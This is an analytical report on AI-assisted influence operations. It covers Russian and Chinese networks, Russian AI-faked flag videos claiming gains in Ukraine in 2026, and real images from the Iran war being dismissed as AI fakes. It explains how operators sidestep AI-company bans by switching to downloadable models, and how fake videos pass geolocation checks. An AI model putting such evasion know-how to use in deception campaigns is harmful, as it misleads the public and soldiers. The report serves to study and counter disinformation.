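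These reports leave out operations that avoided the company's products or used them without being noticed, some of which may have been more successful. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of 34 false claims aimed at France and Germany that Storm-1516, a network with links to the Internet Research Agency, had published since January 2025. The claims had 274 million views, or about 8 million each, a thousand times as many as a typical Stop News video. A network that gets this many views has solved much of its distribution problem.

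The Breakout Scale rates how far a claim spreads, not whether people believe it. Because fact-checks and official denials count as spread, a lie that everybody heard about and nobody believed could rate 5. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it still an open question whether they influence public opinion.

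### Handing the accounts to AI

If popular accounts matter more than good posts, AI that builds and runs accounts would be a bigger change than AI that writes posts. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that works closely with the government. Lawfare reports that GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System" collected millions of data points a day, built psychological profiles and created fake personas that were hard to detect. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the company's platform used DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model, and supercomputers made by Sugon.

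Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy allegedly used its fake personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to answer critics of Hong Kong's 2020 security law, and that it had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not published. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so neither campaign could have used it. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it had already done to voters.

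Other operators have automated the same work in smaller ways. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage replies across several platforms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found groups that set up hundreds of accounts in the names of ordinary people and used them to push one political view for a week, according to WDBO.

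China's largest known effort still needs many people. One ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had the model edit progress reports on what he called "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, along with forged documents and false complaints meant to get dissidents' accounts suspended. Automating accounts saves money for a government with that many employees, and it might let a small group that could never have hired them run an operation at all.

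Fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan have said in interviews that they worry less about outright deception than about operators who make a view look far more popular than it is, and who use AI to work in more languages and avoid detection. Influencers and political consultants in India told the same interviewers that they often make their use of AI obvious because this lowers the legal and reputational risk. They aim to persuade people, which they can do without hiding where a picture came from. Counts of deepfakes would miss both this open use of AI and the false popularity described in Taiwan.

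### Exposure, bans and the American cuts

The BBC and Clemson exposed DCWeekly with thorough evidence, but it made little difference. Within months the operators had opened several sites that used the same methods and posed as news outlets in other American cities. The loss from exposure, L in the formula, was roughly the price of a web address and a template. Readers who stopped trusting DCWeekly had no reason to distrust the next site, and Russia had never put its name to either.

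Account bans also cost the operator little. Musser assumed that getting back into an AI service after a ban takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, which costs about $7 on average. On that assumption, an AI company has to catch about one post in a thousand before bans matter at all, and one in ten before the operator would be better off writing by hand. Free models that anyone can download weaken bans further. If one is 90% as good as the commercial model, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because the operator can switch to the free model.

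A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. His later reports suggested that his colleagues had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They were already running Chinese models on their own machines.

Monitoring is more useful for finding operations than for making them harder to run. OpenAI discovered the Burke Institute because its operators wanted promotional posts, and those posts led investigators to the website, the index and the Telegram channels. Social media companies can usually see a campaign only after it has started, whereas Anthropic says it may see one "while the operation is still being built". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO counts nine influence operations in it, from Russia, Iran, Turkey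 and elsewhere. None of these companies has shown that the people it banned gave up.

European law puts some pressure on the platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the transparency rules of the Digital Services Act. But Vlahčević Lisinski points out that Storm-1516's stories move to Telegram within hours. The Commission has not designated Telegram as a very large platform, so the act's strictest rules do not apply to it. Sanctioned Russian channels on Telegram have reopened under slightly different names.

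In the United States, by contrast, the FBI, the State Department and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, each cut the offices that had exchanged information about foreign operations with private companies in 2025. The Trump administration argued that this work had become censorship of Americans. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, said that summer that private companies would have to help fill the gap.

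Companies can find an operation, but they are badly placed to undo its effects. American diplomats got many editors to correct the AIDS story, but OpenAI did not name any of the outlets that ran the Iranian articles. NPR identified two, and readers of the other ten or so may still not know who wrote the articles.

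## AI-made videos of Russian advances in Ukraine, 2026

Fake videos of Russian victories in Ukraine found an audience more easily in 2026 than most of the operations that OpenAI exposed, because the Russian Defence Ministry posted some of them and President Vladimir Putin cited one of the supposed victories in a call with President Trump. The videos show soldiers raising Russian flags in Ukrainian towns and villages. Some of these soldiers were really there, if only for a few minutes, while others were added with AI to footage of places they had never reached.

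### Flags before AI

Research groups and volunteers map the war daily using publicly available photos and videos, a practice called open-source intelligence (OSINT). Much of the work is geolocation, which means finding where a photo or video was taken by matching its landmarks to maps and satellite images. If a video shows Russian soldiers in a village, the mapmakers have a reason to move the front line on their maps.

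The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, draws one of these maps. According to ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), Russian soldiers had been exploiting the method since at least September 2025. A few men would slip past the Ukrainian positions and hold up a flag for a camera. The footage passed geolocation checks because the place, the men and the flag were real, even if the men controlled nothing beyond the spot where they stood.

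Many Russian soldiers have apparently died making these films. Ukraine's National Guard says that pairs of Russian infantry approach villages near Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region, to film themselves with flags, and that its troops then kill them. This account comes from one side and gives no numbers. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 4, 2026* (2026) says only that such footage often stops early, so viewers cannot see what happened to the men.

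In the formula, the cost of making each item (m) therefore included soldiers' lives, while distribution cost almost nothing, because the ministry and Russia's war bloggers already had large followings on Telegram, a messaging app. In most modern influence operations, distribution is the larger cost. AI cuts the cost of making items, so it was more useful here than it was to the operators of DCWeekly.

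Sources in the Ukrainian command told BBC News Ukraine that Russian units still relied mainly on sending men to infiltrate, and turned to AI when they could not get even a small group into a settlement, according to *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site NV. If so, Russian commanders used AI more to claim places their soldiers could not reach than to save lives.

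### Drawing in the soldier

A blogger close to the Kremlin had already accused Russian state media of using AI to generate videos of Ukrainian troops surrendering, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025). Khomenko's *Russia Turns to AI-Made Victory Videos as Battlefield Gains in Ukraine Stall*, an article from a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that ISW was also describing AI-made flag videos by 11 May 2026. But ISW's September report dates the first AI-altered flag video it saw to 11 June. ISW may have applied a stricter test by then, but it does not explain the difference.

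The maker of such a video starts with real footage of the village, usually from a drone, and uses a video model to add a soldier with a flag. The maker keeps the soldier on screen only briefly by panning, zooming or cutting to a close-up. The fake clip may then be mixed with real flag videos in a montage, much as *The Battle of the Somme* placed its staged attack among real footage.

Some bloggers also supplied a map or reference points. The geolocation was usually correct, since the footage did show the village. Like the SS at Theresienstadt, the makers had worked out what inspectors would check. Geolocating the footage does not establish that the soldier was there.

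### The claimed capture of Kostiantynivka

Kostiantynivka is part of the "fortress belt", a chain of fortified Ukrainian towns in the Donetsk region. On 15 June 2026, Russian sources posted videos of soldiers with flags in several places near the town and in the village of Dovha Balka. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia fakes Kostiantynivka capture as reality* (2026) reports that the Russian Defence Ministry announced the capture of Dovha Balka the same day. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026* (2026) warned that AI appeared to have generated such footage.

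The Russian army was making real progress in the town. Ukrainian military sources put between 100 and 250 Russian soldiers there in mid-June, fewer than the Ukrainians had. By 1 July, ISW judged that Russian forces had some presence in 37% of the town, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, June 26–July 2, 2026* (2026). This progress made the later claim harder to refute than a complete fabrication.

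Late on 3 July, Putin met his senior commanders and announced that Russia had taken Kostiantynivka. Two of the officers described which battalions had captured particular factories, churches and neighbourhoods. Russian officials usually blur the maps at such briefings, but this one was readable, according to *Dispatch, Jun 29–Jul 6, 2026* (2026) by Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent Russian analysts. The group linked this to Putin's planned call with Trump and an upcoming NATO summit.

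The ministry published at least ten videos that day of soldiers holding flags in different parts of the town. ISW could not tell at the time how much of the footage from 3 and 4 July was genuine. In September it classed at least four videos of Kostiantynivka from those two days as suspected or confirmed AI fakes. The others may show real infiltrators, but their presence would be very weak evidence of who held the town.

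On 4 July Putin spoke to Trump. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that Putin had stressed the capture of Kostiantynivka and that Ukraine's European partners had a false idea of the front. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 5, 2026* (2026) argues that the Kremlin expected the call and staged the meeting ahead of it. The timing is consistent with this, but ISW is inferring the motive. Ushakov's account comes from Putin's side and does not show that Trump believed the claim or changed any policy because of it.

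Footage could now reach viewers within a few hours, whereas film of the world wars had often taken weeks to reach a cinema. Most of this speed-up came from phones, drones and Telegram, since footage of a real soldier with a flag could also appear online the same day. AI made it possible to have images ready for a politician's announcement even if no soldier could reach the place. Russian sources did not always have footage ready in time. Putin claimed the town of Svyatohirsk on 1 September, but supporting footage appeared only on 5 September.

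Ukraine's president and its eastern command rejected the Kostiantynivka claim on 4 July. Russian commanders and bloggers also contradicted it by continuing to mention Ukrainian positions inside the town. Russia still had not taken the whole town on 7 September. On 5 September, a channel linked to the Russian 3rd Combined Arms Army posted film of a strike on a Ukrainian position, which it said was in Oleksiievo-Druzhkivka, the next settlement. Analysts traced the position to north-western Kostiantynivka. ISW (2026) thinks the channel lied about the location to avoid contradicting Putin. If so, it used a false caption, a method much older than AI.

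### Thirty-five suspected videos

Between 1 June and 30 August 2026, ISW found at least 35 videos that it suspected had been altered with AI (eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August). Commercial detection software, which examines a video's pixels for signs of AI, flagged at least ten of them with high confidence. ISW appears to use "assessed" only for these videos and "suspected" for the rest, in which analysts saw something wrong that the software did not confirm.

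News reports have blurred the difference between the two counts. NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report of 9 November, calls all 35 videos deepfakes, though it adds that AI "likely" produced or altered them. The software's count of ten is probably too low, because ISW says the software misses alterations that a trained person can plainly see. ISW's count of 35 could include genuine videos, and it leaves out any fakes that ISW did not notice.

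A count of videos also doesn't show how many places a single batch can cover. On 12 August Ukraine announced that it had retaken 26 settlements in a counter-offensive around Oleksandrivka. Over the next three days Voin DV, a Russian blogger who covers the army's eastern grouping, replied to Ukraine's own flag videos by posting flag footage from 29 places in the area. The software found altered scenes from six of the villages. ISW (2026) thinks some of the other footage was old film passed off as new.

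The software attributed the altered videos to two models, OpenAI's Sora and Seedance, which is made by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI had closed Sora's website and app in April, before ISW's count began. The makers could still have used Sora through its version for developers, which OpenAI planned to shut down on 24 September, or the software may have named the wrong model. Suspected fakes kept appearing after that date, so withdrawing Sora does not seem to have stopped them.

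ISW describes the practice as a "grassroots effort" by several bloggers and certain units, not a standard method of the Russian army. It found at least ten regiments and brigades in the videos. Voin DV credited one of them, the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade, with capturing seven settlements more than ten kilometres beyond the Russian front line. In March a Ukrainian military observer had reported that the brigade's superiors had investigated it for exaggerating its gains.

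In the same report, ISW also describes the videos as part of a deliberate Kremlin campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both descriptions could be true if units make the fakes to please their superiors and Moscow then uses whatever it receives. The ministry and the state news agency TASS both published suspected fakes. But the ministry's release of ten videos on the evening of Putin's announcement looks more organised than that, regardless of how many were genuine.

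According to ISW's map, most of the places that Russian sources claimed with assessed or suspected AI footage were still in Ukrainian hands on 31 August. ISW is not neutral in tone, since it calls the Kremlin's picture of the war "delusional". It also estimated Russia's net gain for 2 to 30 June at only 28 square kilometres, while DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, put it at about 80. But General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, claimed 636 for the month, about eight times DeepState's figure.

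### What caught the fakes

Several kinds of check exposed false claims, and most of them took only a few days.

| Russian claim or video | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Flag videos near Kostiantynivka, 15 June | ISW analysts judged that they looked AI-made | Same day |
| Capture of Lisne and Kopani, 30 June and 1 July | Film of Ukrainian troops in both villages | One to three days |
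| Flag video from Bilyi Kolodiaz, 27 July | Visual flaws | One day |
| Capture of Novomykhailivka, 14 August | A Russian blogger rejected the claim | One day |
| Footage from Svyatohirsk, 5 September | A Russian blogger said no Russian troops were near | Same day |
| Putin's claim to Svyatohirsk, 1 September | A Ukrainian general filmed himself in the town | Six days |

The Bilyi Kolodiaz video appeared on Divgen, a Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers. *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains*, published by The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, describes the faults analysts found in it. GeoConfirmed, a geolocation project, found that the drone footage did show the area. But the soldier inexplicably vanished, followed by his flag. Another analyst compared the footage with a satellite image and calculated that the soldier would have been three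 metres wide. A Ukrainian channel found similar faults in a video from Khrystoforivka, where a flag unfurled without wind and a bareheaded soldier disappeared from the head down.

Checking for visual flaws is quick and free, but it may not stay effective, because video models are improving and the makers already keep their soldiers on screen as briefly as possible.

Detection software did worse than people. If all 35 of ISW's suspected videos were fakes, the software flagged fewer than a third of them with high confidence. ISW warns that fakes are getting harder for the software to detect. It does not name the software or report how often it mistakes real footage for fake. That error rate matters just as much, because an analyst who trusted a false alarm would miss a real Russian advance.

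Geolocation alone helped the fakes, because it confirmed that the scenery was real. It was more useful when combined with a map of the fighting. On 14 August Russian sources posted a flag video from the village of Oskil, although ISW had no evidence of Russian forces within 17 kilometres of it. That was reason enough to doubt the video without studying its pixels. Geolocation also confirmed where Ukrainian soldiers had filmed themselves, and it exposed the false caption on the strike in Kostiantynivka.

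Footage from the other side was the most convincing evidence. On 7 September the Ukrainian general Andriy Biletskyi posted a video of himself talking calmly in Svyatohirsk, and a blogger close to the Kremlin accepted it as clear proof that Ukraine held the town. The blogger added that the Russian command should have realised how easily Ukraine could refute the claim. But such a video works only where one side is firmly in control. In Kostiantynivka, small groups from both armies held neighbouring buildings, so no general could have filmed one.

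Russian bloggers are useful witnesses because they support the war and have little reason to help Ukraine. Some objected to the fakes as quickly as professional analysts did, and they may have contacts at the front that outsiders lack. Others spread the fakes, so a blogger's objection to a video is stronger evidence than a blogger's confirmation of one.

These checks did not stop the fakes, and it is unclear whether any of them changed what people believed, because nobody has surveyed the videos' viewers. In October the ministry published a video of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillia. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team pointed out that the flag suddenly seemed to be attached to its pole by the opposite edge, which a poor recording could not explain. Ukrainian troops were still holding lines in the town nearly three weeks after Putin announced its capture.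 By November the fakes were no longer only about flags. On the 15th, a Russian blogger posted a video of what he said was an artillery strike in Druzhkivka. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026), from a Ukrainian outlet, reports that ISW called the clip AI-doctored.

ISW expects that Russian sources may turn to fake satellite images next, since a tool in Google Earth already lets people alter them by typing an instruction. Analysts use satellite images to check other evidence, so a fake one could seem to confirm a false claim. Analysts who get images directly from a satellite company would be much harder to fool.

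### Deceiving their own generals

The most important viewers for some units were probably their own superiors. The Kremlin kept setting deadlines for conquering the rest of the Donetsk region that the army could not meet, and ISW suggests that certain units used AI footage to show that they had met theirs. On 23 July, four days before the Bilyi Kolodiaz video, a pro-war Russian channel wrote about a commander who hid lost ground by sending the ministry a series of flag videos. The channel said his superiors caught him when they noticed a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground. It did not show the video, so the story may be untrue.

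False reports were a problem in the Russian army before anyone used AI to make them. Russian bloggers call them "beautiful reports". A source told the Financial Times that a claimed capture passes from colonel to general, then to the general staff and Putin, by which time "our troops are already retreating". Commanders then order the troops to advance from that ground as if Russia held it. With AI, the officer at the bottom of this chain can produce a video to support his claim, which makes his report harder to question.

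The blogger who accepted Biletskyi's video said that Russian forces cannot call in strikes on a place they claim to hold, and that neighbouring units may plan operations around troops who are not there. *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026), a Finnish article whose title says that soldiers are being sent into a bloodbath, reports a similar warning from a Russian blogger in October. The formula counts only what a state loses when people stop believing its lies, so it leaves out this harm, which came from Russian officers believing them.

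It is less clear whether the fakes deceived Putin. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026) cites a former official who said that Gerasimov briefed Putin up to three times a day, that the military were good at "stringing him along", and that Putin understood this but believed them anyway. In September Putin claimed that Russia had taken 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year. Pressorg24's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине*, a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, gives independent analysts' highest estimate as 1,500. Putin may have believed his figure, but he had good reason to repeat it in negotiations even if he didn't.

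Some officers have reportedly lost their jobs over the videos. On 30 July a Russian source claimed that the commander of the northern grouping had dismissed the head of the regiment named in the Bilyi Kolodiaz video, along with one of his battalion commanders. Within days, Russia's Defence Ministry still claimed to have captured the village, while Ukraine's general staff said the Russians were stuck ten kilometres away. On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee reported that the army had removed another regiment's commander, near Dobropillia, for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of advances. ISW could not say whether this was the start of a serious effort against false reports or an isolated case.

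## Real images dismissed as AI in Iran, 2025–2026

On 2 March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small graves on X. He said they were for more than 160 girls who had died when bombs hit their primary school. Opponents of his government quickly called the picture AI-generated, but it was genuine. Analysts studying images from Iran often had to show that pictures of real suffering were genuine, while those studying Ukraine that year were showing that videos of Russian victories were false.

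### The graves at Minab

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war. Iran put the death toll at 168. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, reports that at least 121 children and 26 teachers died. It also reports that Sky News and the research group Forensic Architecture later found that a second round of bombs hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were still there.

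*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) attributes the AI accusation to Iranian opposition accounts abroad, without naming any. The best-documented accuser, Shashank Shekhar Jha, did not mention AI. Jha, a lawyer in India who supports the governing party, wrote on 3 March that the photograph showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His post had more than 600,000 views when Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, examined it. The next day he said the same about a different picture of the same cemetery.

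Reuters had published the photograph on 2 March, crediting an Iranian news agency. About 27 hours after the minister's post, New York Times journalist Malachy Browne posted the verification that Alimardani and Rigot cite. Alt News separately matched another of the burial pictures to the cemetery in Minab using Google's satellite view.

A fake burial picture was also widely shared. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined the picture, which did not match the Iranian photographs, and an expert in image forensics judged it AI-generated. The account behind the earliest copy Full Fact could find had openly said so. Anyone who had learned that this picture was fake had some reason to suspect the real one. The German broadcaster DW reported that other people claimed a genuine video of the strike came from Peshawar, in Pakistan.

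### Warnings that people did not trust

Some Iranians had already doubted true reports of deaths in June 2025, during the 12-day war with Israel. According to Alimardani and Rigot, these Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating the toll until they saw the damage. The government had spent decades denying its own abuses. Goebbels had the same trouble getting foreigners to believe him about Katyn, but Iran's government was doubted by its own citizens while they were being bombed.

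Iranians also distrusted information from Israel. Israel told residents of Tehran to leave parts of the city, but some warnings described the areas vaguely or wrongly, and others came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated alongside the real ones. Families had to decide within hours whether to believe a warning, so a check that took 27 hours, as at Minab, would have come too late.

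Alimardani and Rigot do not say how many people doubted the reports or stayed at home because of their doubts. Their account is based on what Iranians told researchers and on what was circulating at the time, and the blackout would have made a proper survey almost impossible.

### Fake strikes and real views

Iranian news outlets gave readers good reason to doubt images. In June 2025 Fars News, Nour News and Shargh published a video showing Tel Aviv before and after the war, and EDMO found that nearly all of its footage was AI-generated. In 2026 the New York Times counted more than 110 AI fakes in the first two weeks of the war, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. An Iranian outlet had already posted a fake satellite image of a wrecked American base in Qatar when ISW's analysts wrote that they expected Russia to turn to such images next. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports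 that the picture had nonsensical coordinates and an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) reports the largest view counts. Its *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks on X with 41 accounts in total. Posts from the network it calls BRICS4CLICKS had 772 million views in the first month of the war, and those from the other, Verified4War, had more than 370 million. Both networks bought verification badges, and X's recommendation system showed their posts to people who did not follow them.

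Not all of those billion views were of fakes. The most viewed BRICS4CLICKS post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. A video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, with 11 million views, was labelled as AI-generated. The network's AI footage of captured American soldiers and falling American jets had no label and received millions of views. Verified4War did best with an old-fashioned rumour that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, which drew more than 43 million views across its posts.

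ISD found no proof that Iran ran either network and could not tell whether the motive was political or financial. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, found that people were earning money from AI fakes of the war, including false satellite images. Together, the fakes had hundreds of millions of views. Much like Vitagraph in 1898, some of these people made money from faked scenes of war, though their viewers did not have to buy tickets.

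Iran's opponents also spread fake images. In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the government's killing of protesters in January. The killings were real, and witnesses had risked arrest to photograph blood on a pavement in Shiraz, pointing their phones at the ground because lifting them was too dangerous. BBC and Full Fact journalists exposed Yakoby's image as a fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the government, which could cite one proven fake to dismiss all the other evidence.

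### Mockery that hides nothing

Iran's most famous videos of the war were obviously not real footage. On 7 March, Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet, began making English-language AI videos with Lego-style figures. They showed Donald Trump sweating over petrol prices or taking orders from Netanyahu. A team of fewer than ten people made them, according to the NUS Middle East Institute's *Iran's Plastic Propaganda Coup*.

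Explosive Media did not disguise its pictures, but its sponsor was harder to identify. The outlet presents itself as independent and asks for donations in cryptocurrency. *Explosive Media*, by RRM Canada, a government unit that tracks foreign influence, links one of the outlet's presenters to the social media team of Saeed Jalili, a senior Iranian security official. According to *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the outlet's representative told the BBC that Iran's government was a "customer". This is grey propaganda, to use the older term.

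RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million people saw the videos in March, but it also gives that figure as the number of views, which would mean fewer people. Only about 4% of the views came from Russia or Iran.

Iranian embassies joined in under their own names. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys." Sikora and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, found that official Iranian accounts received about 900 million views in the first 50 days of the war, up from 55 million in the 50 days before it. The accounts posted almost four times as often, and views per post rose from about 5,000 to about 22,000. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) gives 597 million views for a similar set of accounts, probably because it counts diplomatic missions and leaves out ministers.

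| Item from the 2026 war | Would a viewer take it for real? | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Posts saying that Netanyahu was dead (one network) | Yes | 43 million |
| The most viewed of those posts | Yes | 16.5 million |
| AI video of Jesus slapping Trump into a fire (Iran's embassy in Tajikistan) | No | 24.1 million |
| AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, with a label | Perhaps | 11 million |
| AI video of Trump singing "Blockade, blockade" (Iran's embassy in South Africa) | No | 8.8 million |

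An open joke could therefore spread at least as widely as a lie, without the risk of exposure. Sikora and Bodnar think the accounts recast Iran as a witty underdog and helped people ignore its human rights record, but they infer this from likes, shares and views. Nobody asked viewers whether their opinions had changed. People can easily enjoy a joke about Trump without thinking better of Iran's government, and what Cull calls "frame spoiling" does not require that change of opinion.

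On 6 March the White House posted clips in which shots from *Top Gun* and *Braveheart* led into real footage of American strikes, and a voice from a video game announced a "flawless victory". In another, the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants asked whether viewers wanted to see him do it again. The fictional material was easy to recognize, and the main known effect was disgust, including from a Chicago cardinal quoted in Gateway Journalism Review's *War propaganda in the Age of AI*.

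Trump's own post of late August is harder to classify. He published two AI videos of explosions engulfing Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal, with the words "Kharg island being blown to smithereens!!!" No such attack had happened, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported, and Iran called the post "laughable". Vice President JD Vance said that Trump "likes to switch it up on social media a little bit", according to PBS's *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up' by posting AI video* (2026). But readers could reasonably have believed the post, because American and Iranian forces had just exchanged fire for the first time in a month, and Trump had said in July that the United States had already hit the island two or three times while sparing the oil.

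Oil prices are the closest thing to a measure of how far people believe such posts, because traders lose money when they guess wrong. Axios' *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (2026), published ten days before Vance's remark, found that prices had been moving less and less in response to Trump's posts about the war. The posts seem to have lost credibility, and that would include the true ones. But traders may have reacted less partly because they had learned more about American aims. An analyst told Axios that they had overreacted in the first weeks, when they knew very little about those aims.

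### The liar's dividend

Trump also attributed evidence against his own side to AI. In March he blamed Iran for the strike on the Minab school. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, report that researchers and journalists found evidence that a Tomahawk missile hit the area, and only the United States had Tomahawks in this war. Pamuk and Singh (2026), in *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*, report that an initial American military inquiry found US forces likely responsible, which the Pentagon has not acknowledged.

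On 14 July a Fox News interviewer asked Trump about pictures of what appeared to be Tomahawk fragments at the site. He conceded that a mistake was possible, then said, without offering evidence, that it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI generated". He said much the same about film of weeping crowds in Iran, adding, "Who would know?", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Trey Yingst Interviews President Trump at the White House* (2026).

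In 2018, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a liar gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. The liar doesn't have to prove the evidence is fake, only create doubt about it.

A flood of fakes helps people who dismiss genuine pictures as fake, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose accusers denounce every fake picture and one in five genuine ones. If 10 in 1,000 pictures are fake, they denounce those 10 and 198 genuine ones, so a denounced picture has about a 5% chance of being fake. If 250 in 1,000 are fake, they denounce those 250 and 150 genuine ones, and the chance rises to about 63%. The accusers are no more honest or careful than before, but a sensible viewer now ought to take them seriously. Viewers can only guess the share of fakes, so anything that makes fakes seem common has the same effect.

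Five experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) partly support the idea. More than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then saw a made-up response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation won politicians more support among people of different parties than silence or an apology did. The tactic worked when people had read about the scandal but did very little when they had seen it on video.

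That is only partly reassuring about war footage. Video was much harder to fake when the researchers ran these experiments, so dismissing real footage as fake is more plausible now. People also know less about a street in Minab than about their own politicians.

In two online experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned people about deepfakes, which are realistic AI videos of things that never happened. The warnings did not help people pick out the altered videos, but made them more likely to say that real videos were fake. A government that warns its citizens about deepfakes may therefore make it easier for liars to dismiss real videos as fake.

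### Forensics for show

Some accusers in 2026 offered what looked like scientific proof. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, the photographer Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for a state-affiliated news agency. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs and answers from two chatbots, and concluded that the photographs were very likely AI-generated. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) showed the heatmaps to two specialists. Neither thought they looked like the output of real forensic tools, and one believed the heatmaps themselves were AI-generated.

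Kouchari had edited his pictures heavily, and he posted the originals next to the edited versions to show that the people in them had not changed. The post got 615 likes before he deleted it. Better evidence already existed, because a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position.

A week later an account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute disputed the authenticity of a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which looks for parts of an image that have lost more or less detail to compression than the rest. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, which compresses the whole picture again, so the result showed nothing about the original. The thread was viewed more than 600,000 times. The newspaper explained the mistake publicly, but by then many Iranians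 abroad had made up their minds.

### AI or old lies?

Most of the disbelief in Iran did not depend on AI. People doubted the death toll in June 2025 without seeing any picture, because they knew who was announcing it. Jha's false claim about Indonesia and the one about Peshawar used a method that a British minister used in 1901 against a photograph of a starving girl. The fake heatmaps worked, anlen and Alimardani think, because they confirmed what people already suspected about state media. In the 1940s, officials who remembered the corpse factory story also dismissed true reports.

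Official lying continued during the war. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, claimed without evidence that more than 500 American troops had died. The Pentagon played down the damage to American bases, which the American Enterprise Institute later estimated at about $5 billion.

However, AI can make people disbelieve a source that has no history of lying. Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, had no government behind him and no record of deceiving anyone, but Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation. Their evidence was the garbled English embroidery on his blanket, which is common on cheap textiles but also a familiar fault of AI images. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a real photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al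 Shifa hospital, and others circulated the altered image as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. Without AI, the accusers could still have said that the man was acting, but they would have had no image to cite as proof.

No study has measured how much past lying and AI each contributed to people dismissing real images, and both work by making people think more pictures are fake. Past lying seems to have mattered more in Iran, where people distrusted the government long before they had heard of image generators, but AI let anyone accuse anyone else of faking a picture.

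### Signing a photograph

A provenance record is meant to prevent such disputes. A camera that supports the system calculates a short code from the data in each picture, and changing even one pixel would change the code. The camera stores the code with the time and the type of device, then signs the record with a secret key kept inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate. Editing software adds a signed entry listing the changes.

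The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI joined later. Leica, Sony and Nikon have sold cameras that sign pictures, and Google's Pixel 10 phones sign them automatically.

Provenance records are most vulnerable on the way to the viewer. Many platforms strip the record when somebody uploads a file, and the picture then looks like one that never had a record. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. Cameras can also produce false records. Nikon withdrew its certificates in 2025 after a photographer got a camera to sign an image that it had not taken.

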